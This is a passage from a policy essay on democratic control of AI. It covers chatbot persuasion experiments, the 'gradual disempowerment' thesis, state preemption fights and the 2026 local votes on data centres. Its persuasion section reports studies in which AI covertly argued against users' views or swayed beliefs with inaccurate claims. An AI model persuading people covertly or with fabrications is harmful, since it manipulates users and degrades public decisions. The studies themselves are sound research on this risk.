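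Both studies measured voting, which is much easier to count than willingness to listen to an opponent. No one has yet shown that a town with stronger civic habits makes wiser decisions about technology. An organiser can benefit from such habits where they exist but need not wait for them, because the people Neblo studied were willing to deliberate even though they had little practice.

### How far AI can sway public opinion

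Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Two experiments in 2026 tested how much these conversations could change political opinions, and their results appear to conflict.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional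 canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

AI seems to have won because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

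People can leave a conversation with an AI feeling better informed when they are not, which is a serious problem for the information test in a public decision. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions, and the truth had no consistent advantage. But instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

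Most of the effect on opinion also wears off. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

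The second experiment was closer to ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same, then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

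The two results are fairly consistent, since AI persuades people who sit through an argument, but a chatbot cannot make its users do that. Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments, which pay people to listen, probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues in which AI is cheaper than traditional methods, but not radically cheaper: persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 without it, including the cost of reaching people.

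Campaigns in 2026 had trouble getting that attention. One Democratic firm sent more than 3 million AI-run text messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*), or roughly one for every 86 texts. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterms* reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Republicans sponsored most of them and lost badly. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads and because watching a video differs from having a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that the laboratory results carry over to real campaigns and concluded that they do not. The experts CNA interviewed were more cautious, since some covert operations may not have been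 discovered yet.

A public decision about AI may be more exposed to influence from chatbots than an ordinary election. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure on data centres, or a member of a citizens' assembly who uses one to prepare, is already giving it the attention that campaigns struggle to buy. The company behind the chatbot may also have a stake in the answer. Ordinary use looks fairly safe so far. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shifted opinions when researchers told them to argue a side, but had no detectable effect when they only gave information. The danger depends heavily on instructions that users can't see. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. A one-point shift would rarely change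 the result, but it could decide a close referendum if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone the same way.

### Whether governments will still need citizens

Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers who wanted taxes and soldiers had to bargain with the people who could supply them, and that these bargains helped produce rights and representative institutions. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and those people can refuse an order.

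*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' work and cooperation without any sudden takeover. If AI did most of the work, governments would raise most of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to keep people educated, productive and content. With automated surveillance and weapons, a state would need fewer soldiers and police officers, who might disobey orders, and could stop protests before they grew. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow. Each government would feel pressure to automate, because a rival that did so faster could overtake it. Elections might continue, but a government would lose little by ignoring what voters wanted. AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the process harder to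 reverse.

An experiment supports one step in this argument. The economist Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property-tax campaign in a large Congolese city, where collectors visited a random selection of 356 neighbourhoods. Residents of the visited neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend government town halls or submit evaluations of the government's work. Taxation therefore seems to make people demand a say, at least in a weak state that had hardly taxed them before. The experiment doesn't show that a government will stop listening to people once it no longer needs their money.

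Kulveit and colleagues base that claim on rentier states, which get their money from sources such as oil and so can depend less on their citizens. The evidence is disputed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. Pensioners are also hard to explain with the theory, because they do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that human judges and officials protect their votes.

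Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that such a change would provoke. People also react to what they expect, much as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. On this view, the fear of losing control could change the course of AI long before machines replaced most workers.

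The American backlash of 2026 fits Jedlička's account better than a picture of people drifting passively into irrelevance. But he somewhat overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out, since they do discuss protest and argue that AI would make it less effective. Timing matters most, because strikes, tax refusal and mass protest work while a government needs the people involved. Jedlička's objection gives no assurance that resistance would succeed once that need had gone, and nobody can yet check forecasts of how quickly it might go. If Norway is any guide, citizens would do well to get their rights over these decisions into law while the state still depends on them.

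## Choosing which community decides and what it is asked

Before anyone can vote or deliberate on AI, someone has to decide who belongs to the group. A town's residents, a state's voters and a country's citizens could each use a fair process and reach different conclusions about the same data centre. Political theorists call the question of who belongs the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that democracy can't solve it by its own methods, because a vote on who may vote already needs a list of voters.

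### Who has a claim to decide

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini sets out two rivals. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to those who must obey the decision, and the affinity principle only to those who share a nation, society or culture.

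Applied to AI, the all-affected principle covers a huge number of people, since a model released in California could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya. Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in the group. The only safe electorate is therefore everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly the whole world. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* narrows the claim to people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* questions whether being affected gives anyone a claim to take part, and argues that neither fairness nor equal relations between people can supply one. An organiser can leave that dispute open, because the principle works well as a checklist of people to hear from even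 if it can't determine who gets a vote.

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest level that can make them effectively, so it usually favors a smaller group. Local people know local conditions, and each vote counts for more in a small electorate. The European Union's treaties include a version of the principle, under which the Union, outside its exclusive powers, should act only where member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves.

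The two principles conflict when a decision has spillovers, meaning effects on people outside the polity that makes it. Suppose a data centre would bring a town of 5,000 people $8 million a year in taxes, while new power lines for it would add $3 a year to the bills of 6 million electricity customers. The town would gain $1,600 per person each year and probably vote yes, even though the customers would lose a total of $18 million a year. But if all 6 million customers had an equal vote, they could also overrule the town on noise and water, which hardly concern them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. This is a sensible aim, but there is no agreed way to measure a stake.

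Splitting the decision usually works better than looking for one compromise electorate. The town can decide about its land while the state's utility regulator decides who pays for the power lines. For each part, the organiser looks for the lowest level of government that has the legal power to decide, can enforce the result, and covers enough territory that the company can't escape by moving next door. If outsiders would still suffer serious harm, a higher level can set minimum rules or require compensation. If no political community includes everyone affected, the best choice is often the one that controls the developer, with some formal way for outsiders to be heard.

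| Decision | Who feels the effects | Which polity fits | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siting a data centre | Neighbours most; electricity customers across the region; AI users everywhere, slightly | Town or county for land and local water; state or regional regulator for electricity prices | May the company build here, and within what limits on water and noise? |
| AI in schools | Pupils, parents and teachers, with few spillovers apart from pupils' data | School district for classroom use; state or nation for data protection | At what ages, and for which tasks, may pupils use AI? |
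| Licensing a frontier model | Anyone whom a misused or faulty model could harm, in any country | National government, or a union of states | How much risk to outsiders should block a release, and who must prove it? |
| Limiting the pace of frontier development | Everyone, including people not yet born | The states that host the leading developers, acting together | When should our government limit training, and should it do so if rivals refuse? |

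Politicians who disagree about AI regulation still agree on parts of this table. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 is hostile to state AI laws, but it would leave the siting of data centres to local authorities and let states choose the AI tools they buy for education, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to protect the states' power over AI and to seek international coordination on the pace of AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Those requests are consistent, because a state can protect its own consumers but can't slow a worldwide race. A world public, if one could exist, would fit the last row of the table better than any group of states.

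### The dispute over preemption

The hardest disagreement in the United States is about the third row, and it is over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, the Trump administration looked for ways around Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists them. The executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

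EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has this power. It is right about the president, who can't repeal a state law by order. Agencies can sometimes override state laws, but only with authority from Congress, and no court has yet ruled on the commission's theory.

Federal pressure can work without a ruling. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. The bill had cleared a lower-house committee without dissent, but then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

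Congress has come closer to a compromise. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft bill that would have let states regulate how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This ban would cover much of New York's RAISE Act and similar laws in California and Illinois.

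On 19 November Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet signed on. On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether federal restrictions should override state ones. Congress has not yet passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws.

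The industry's case for a single national rule is mostly about cost. In a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, pointed to states that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Conflicts like this are real, and they hurt small firms most. The association's headline estimate, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, is a much weaker argument. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association simply assumes.

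A better argument is that one state's decisions spill over into others. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California's legislature forces a change in it, Texans, who have no vote in California, get the changed model too.

Supporters of state laws answer that states are "laboratories of democracy", an idea from Justice Louis Brandeis in 1932. One state can try a rule, and others can copy it or avoid it. This works well for AI in schools or in hiring, where the effects appear locally and fairly soon, but less well for rare catastrophes, because states can't learn much from an event that none of them has had. States also don't always finish their experiments. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, while the AI company xAI and the Justice Department were suing, so nobody found out how the original would have worked.

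Fiefia would give Washington the catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division follows from subsidiarity, but it depends on Congress making a decent rule and keeping it up to date. Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judged it worse than nothing because of its sweeping preemption. Fiefia objected to its three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal floor handles this danger better than a ceiling because states can still act if Congress falls behind. Companies would still face some differences between state laws, though, and a court would probably have to decide which of two quite different laws protects people more.

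### Himmelreich's objection

All of this assumes that the public should have more say over AI. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He grants that some exercises of power need democratic authority, for instance because they coerce people or have a pervasive impact on their lives. But in his view AI doesn't have such an impact by itself, because it always works within an institution, such as a police force or a welfare office, that already has the power. If that institution answers to voters, a separate public process for its software is redundant.

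It also takes a lot of time. An assembly of 100 people that meets for five weekends takes about 8,000 hours in total. Himmelreich argues that the people with the worst grievances have the least time and money to take part, so wider participation can produce new injustices. He adds that participants have moral blind spots, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make existing agencies and administrators more democratic.

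Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer Himmelreich partly on his own terms. Social media networks and search engines shape millions of lives and couldn't exist without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to attribute their impact to some older institution. Governments' fraud-detection systems are also coercive, and civil servants in Dutch municipalities have introduced algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* raises a different problem, which is that AI already influences the democratic processes Himmelreich would rely on.

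Wielinga and Buijsman also think people deserve a voice even if it doesn't improve the outcome. They cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining the algorithm didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may simply have found the algorithm's division hard to improve on. To address cost, they suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who can't take part. Payment helps with the unfairness but makes the process more expensive.

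Himmelreich's objection is persuasive for most AI decisions, but much less so for powerful AI. A hospital's scheduling software doesn't need its own assembly if the hospital is properly accountable. But when Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, no democratic institution was responsible for deciding whether it should, so public involvement would not have duplicated anything. The objection is most useful for choosing which decisions to put to citizens. Their time is best spent on decisions that coerce people or reshape their lives, that existing bodies can't or won't make properly, and that depend more on values than on facts.

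### What a public may not or cannot settle

Even the right community can't decide everything. A majority may not vote away a minority's basic rights, and in the United States companies have some constitutional rights too. During a public quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of AI, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that this violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. A recommendation from an assembly would not have made the government's action any more lawful. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* warns that the government may appeal and that another court may rule the other way.

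Some company objections fail. xAI asked a district court to suspend California's law on disclosing training data, but the court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* covers the appeal. An organiser should get legal advice before the process starts and tell participants which limits are constitutional and which are ordinary laws that a legislature could change.

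Citizens also can't answer technical questions, such as whether a model can break into a bank, just by discussing them. But officials often can't answer them either. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, complains that officials make consequential decisions without verified measurements. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* adds that a few private firms hold most of the expertise.

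People can also mistake value judgments for technical ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private inspectors would assess whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That means deciding how many deaths a faster search for new medicines is worth. A citizens' assembly could reasonably set the standard for the inspectors to apply.

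### Writing the question

An open question, such as "How should our schools use AI?", lets participants propose things the organisers never thought of, but it also tends to produce a long list of vague recommendations. A closed question, such as "May teachers use AI to mark essays?", gets an answer that a school board can carry out, but whoever wrote it has chosen the options. An assembly has time for an open question and a ballot measure needs a closed one, so an assembly can develop the options and voters can then choose between them.

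The options that organisers leave out can matter more than the ones they offer. In 2020 Climate Assembly UK asked its members how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament had already set the date, so members weren't asked to choose it, and campaigners who wanted a much earlier date objected. With AI, the option organisers are most likely to leave out is not building the system. An authority may have good reasons to exclude an option, such as a lack of legal power, but it should publish the exclusions and the reasons before anyone agrees to take part.

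Small changes in wording can change many votes. In an American survey experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 per cent of people said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of a similar group said it should "forbid" them. A proposal to forbid a training run may therefore get less support than a proposal not to allow it. Before Scotland's independence referendum of 2014, the Scottish government wanted to begin the question with "Do you agree". The Electoral Commission, an independent body, tested this on voters, found that it could nudge them towards yes, and got the phrase removed. In Harwood, a dispute over a data centre became partly about wording. Someone with no stake in the result should write questions about AI, invite comments from both sides on the draft, and test it on ordinary readers.

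Signs of a badly drawn remit often appear early. Participants keep asking about an option that isn't on the list, or spend the first day arguing about what the question means. Later, both sides may claim the same result as a victory, or the recommendations may go to a body that can't act on them. *Why Most Efforts Towards Democratic AI Fall Short* criticizes advocates for treating public governance as a cure-all without clear mechanisms or authority, and recommendations commonly go to a powerless body when they do.

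Organisers can catch most of these faults in advance by writing down every plausible answer and what the authority would do after each one. For example, a county that asks its residents "How can we attract responsible AI investment?" will build the data centre whatever they reply.

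## Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and supported limits in 40 of them. National Law Review calls this the largest group of such measures to date. Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000 people, apparently held the first such vote that April (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). Its residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to get their approval before creating a large tax-incentive district, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

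### What the voters approved

Press reports disagree about how many measures there were. The figure of 41 comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. Chen's *Election results 2026* also cites Ballotpedia but gives at least 50 for the whole year, including votes in the spring and in December. Redbud Consulting, a firm that tracks these votes, counted 45 on 3 November alone.

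The gap between 41 and 45 probably depends on what counts as a separate measure. In Ohio, for example, WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists four referendums in Wilmington on parcels of land beside a single proposed campus. Ohio had 21 measures if these count separately and 18 if they count as one. Adding the votes that removed Urbana's mayor and three Piqua commissioners from office raises the total from 21 to 25. Ballotpedia and Redbud both found about 21 in Ohio, though, so the difference between their totals must come from other states. Both found that the side wanting limits lost only once.

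Only five of the measures were full bans, according to the Ballotpedia figures in Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Twelve were partial bans and three were six-month pauses in Maine. Many reports still called the measures bans, including The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Other measures gave residents a say over each project. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers who want tax incentives must first post a bond to guarantee the jobs and tax revenue they promise.

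The most common limit was 25 megawatts of electrical demand. Critics cited by National Law Review say this is hard to measure, rests on outdated averages and may be lower than the level at which utilities treat a customer as large. The limit allows an ordinary data centre, but it would effectively ban AI campuses like those planned for Harwood and Mandan, North Dakota, which would draw 280 and 300 megawatts.

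In the first December vote, on 1 December, about 65 per cent of some 1,006 voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre, along with a 65 per cent cut in its property tax for 30 years. The developer, Serverfarm, has to repay the bonds. Construction had already begun, and the vote was only on the financing. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) gives two explanations for the result, and both could be right. A state representative who backed the project said residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbours, officials and the company. Debra Hobbs, who helped to force the vote, thought the company's local spending, including $150,000 for the schools, had won people over.

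In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) lists two votes still to come. Hollis, Maine, will decide on 8 December whether to pause new data centres for 180 days, and Mandan will decide on 15 December whether to ban those of 25 megawatts or more.

### Harwood

Harwood has fewer than 1,000 people and lies ten miles from Fargo. *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of both places signed nondisclosure agreements with a developer, Applied Digital, in July 2025. Harwood residents learned of the $3 billion data centre in August. More than 100 people came to the first public meeting on 25 August, which McDonald (2025) covered in *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition*. In September the city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland and construction began. Opponents say only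 21 days passed between the announcement and the start of work, though dates in the local press suggest about four weeks.

Mayor Blake Hankey does not regret signing the agreement. He told Business Insider, as reported in Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da" centrelor de date AI*, that without it the data centre would almost certainly be in Fargo and Harwood would get no taxes from it. He had some reason to worry, because Fargo tried to annex the site and gave up only in December 2025. Blueconomy's *Harwood, l'unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* puts the expected property tax at about $1.65 million a year, six times what the town collected in 2024.

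Michael Swartz, a software developer who had lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, and other residents formed a group called Voices of Harwood. By January 2026 they had drafted an amendment to the town's charter. It would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the council could approve a large project. In August the group gathered 91 signatures in three days, more than the 40 it needed.

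Swartz says the text on the ballot differed significantly from what his group had submitted. In *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026), he says the rewritten summary made the proposal sound so burdensome that he would probably have voted against it himself if he had read nothing else. Hankey says the amendment was imprecise, applied to any large business and would have cost too much for such a small town.

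The regional chamber of commerce campaigned against the amendment. The chamber claimed that it would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). That is more than the town's 2024 tax revenue, if Blueconomy's figures are right. Councilman Chris Higgins warned that Applied Digital might take its land out of the town, which would then lose the taxes on it. The amendment would not have affected the two buildings under construction, but it would have covered later expansions, and the campus could grow to 900 acres.

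Harwood rejected the amendment by 325 votes to 105. The vote was about how to approve future projects, so the many newspaper reports that called it a vote for data centres were misleading, as even Hankey has said. In Ohio, too, rules of that kind were less popular than bans and caps. New review procedures passed with 53 per cent in Sprigg and 60 per cent in Monroe Township, and Grove City's voter-approval rule got 54.6 per cent. The state's 11 bans and caps averaged about 73 per cent, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The comparison is rough because these are different towns, but voters may be less willing to support extra procedure than a ban or cap.

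Harwood and Clarksville, the only places to side with developers this year, both voted after construction had started. By then residents could no longer avoid the noise and traffic by voting against the developers, but they could still lose the tax revenue.

### How the questions reached the ballot

Residents needed a legal right to force these votes. An initiative lets citizens propose a law themselves, and a referendum lets them challenge one that officials have passed. Only about half of American states allow initiatives or referendums on state laws, and local rights vary by city. Citizens started more than half of the November measures, according to Mother Jones.

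Even where residents have the right to petition for a vote, officials and courts can block or delay it. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives. Ottawa, Kansas, voted only because two residents sued after the city commission ignored their petition. A judge ordered the vote in October, and 71.85 per cent then approved a ten-year ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, as O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*.

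Signature thresholds were within reach of volunteers in most small places:

| Place | Signatures needed | Signatures submitted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwood, North Dakota | 40 | 91 | Reached the ballot |
| Wilmington, Ohio | 1,122 | 1,529 | Reached the ballot |
| Joplin, Missouri | about 5,000 | about 2,800 | Fell short |
| Frederick County, Maryland | 15,611 | 24,053 | Election board found enough valid |
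| Ohio, statewide ban above 25 megawatts | 413,487 | none | Organisers postponed it to 2027 |

Wilmington's threshold was high as a proportion, at 35 per cent of the turnout in the last election for governor, but it came to 1,122 people. A few volunteers can find that many by knocking on doors, but they can't find 413,487 that way.

People also signed because data centres would affect them where they live. Ohio residents told WVXU that they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, and about officials who kept projects quiet. Few of them would have had such specific complaints about the release of an AI model.

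Local organisers turned the complaints into legal text. In Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and volunteers helped more than a dozen communities draft measures. Ottawa's group formed only in May, and its leaders included a Democrat and a Republican. A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide, but this figure comes from one side and may be unreliable. In Harwood, Swartz told Thornton and Ford that the chamber matched his group's mailers one for one, though he was paying with his own money.

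Opponents in Minnesota ran for office instead, and several won council seats. Arola reports in *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers* that turnout rose 48 per cent from 2022 in Farmington's council race and 61 per cent in Faribault, compared with 13 per cent statewide. The large number of candidates probably explains part of the local increases.

### How well informed the voters were

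No published survey seems to have tested what these voters knew, so the evidence is indirect. Some did their own research. Mark Kerkvliet, a Harwood resident, opposed the amendment after the local electricity cooperative assured him that the data centre wouldn't raise bills. In Ottawa, some residents said they knew too little about the effects to feel comfortable, and supporters saw the ban as a way to gain time to get answers. That is a fair reason for a pause, but ten years is a long one. The city commission can't repeal the ban before then, though voters can.

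Useful facts were often secret or disputed. Mayors who had signed nondisclosure agreements could not discuss a project when residents most needed to hear about it. Applied Digital says its campus won't raise other customers' rates and will need only as much water as two households, but it is not a neutral source. A short, independent briefing, like those some citizen panels write for voters, would have helped in most of these towns.

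Applied Digital says it holds many more meetings than the law requires. After the Ohio results, Brad Tietz, regional director of the industry trade group the Data Center Coalition, said companies must earn trust before they start building and explain their projects more openly. Public meetings may not be enough. Clarksville held several, but Hobbs says many residents first heard about the project when construction began.

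### What a vote can stop

A developer with a permit can often finish its project whatever voters decide later, because it has a vested right, a legal protection against rules that change after an approval. In many states this protection begins only once the developer has a permit and has spent a substantial amount, while in some a complete application is enough. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead, so the November limits will mainly affect later ones.

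The timing of a vote therefore matters a great deal. In Mandan, the developer, Stark Power, has not yet received approval, and its representative says there is "no path forward" if the ban passes (Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026)). An organiser should find out when a developer's rights vest under state law before collecting signatures.

Even a clear vote against data centres can end up in court. Emporia, Kansas, approved a ten-year moratorium and is still waiting for a ruling on whether the vote was legal, as Holzman notes in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*. State legislatures can also usually preempt local bans.

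### Where the projects go instead

Bans could push data centres towards places that are poorer or less organised. Applied Digital first looked at Fargo, a city of about 136,000, but moved to Harwood after objecting to Fargo's building and franchise fees, according to Fargo's mayor at the time. A ban can certainly move a project if fees can. Towns that need money also have more reason to accept data centres. Port Washington's mayor, Ted Neitzke, said the thought of having no development kept him awake, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026).

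CBPP, a research institute that studies state budgets, finds that the communities hosting data centres are disproportionately communities of colour. New limits elsewhere could make this worse, but it is too early to know where developers will take the projects that voters rejected in November.

Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ban, thinks neighbouring towns should share the burden by each hosting a 25-megawatt centre. Replacing one campus the size of Mandan's would take 12 such towns, and companies that train large models want their computers close together. Statewide minimum standards would protect poor towns better.

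Industry groups reply that towns with bans will lose jobs and investment. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centres with $9.1 billion of the state's economy and 69,600 jobs in 2025, but that includes temporary construction work. Permanent jobs are far fewer, with just over 200 promised at Clarksville's $6.6 billion project.

### What the votes say about AI

We can learn little from most of these votes about how people want AI to be used. Kerkvliet told reporters that he liked neither data centres nor AI but thought the project was good for the town. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could just as sensibly vote against a noisy data centre near a school.

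National polls show the same gap. *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (MeteoWeb, 2026) cites exit polls in which 76 per cent of voters opposed a new data centre in their community and 57 per cent expected AI to do society more harm than good. On those figures, at least 19 per cent of voters opposed a local data centre without expecting AI to do more harm than good.

The companies seem to have taken the votes as complaints about local costs. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and to introduce new environmental plans, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If enough towns adopt limits, a shortage of sites may still slow AI development, although none of these towns has asked its voters whether they want that.

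## Choosing the participants

Every eligible adult in Harwood could vote on the town's data-centre amendment, but nobody gave them several days to study it first. A discussion that gives people that time has room for perhaps 100 participants, so an organiser has to choose them, and every method of choosing leaves somebody out.

### Whom each method leaves out

An open invitation is the cheapest way to recruit participants. In 2025 a group of French companies and public bodies invited anyone interested to propose ideas about AI and vote on them online. The results page, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques*, lists 33,922 participants. Even a group that large can be unrepresentative, because people who choose to take part may differ from those who don't. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way doesn't reduce this self-selection bias. An open invitation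 also misses people who never hear of it or who assume it isn't meant for them.

Elections leave out people without the money, contacts or desire to campaign. Nicholas Carnes found in *The Cash Ceiling* (2018) that working-class Americans, who make up more than half of the labour force, had never held more than about 2 per cent of the seats in Congress.

Another option is to reserve seats for stakeholders, organisations with an interest in the matter, such as companies, unions and charities. They bring expertise, but people no organisation represents get no seat. The University of Edinburgh held a one-day stakeholder assembly on data and AI with 99 participants. It then announced the results under the headline *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, which suggests it did not think stakeholders were enough.

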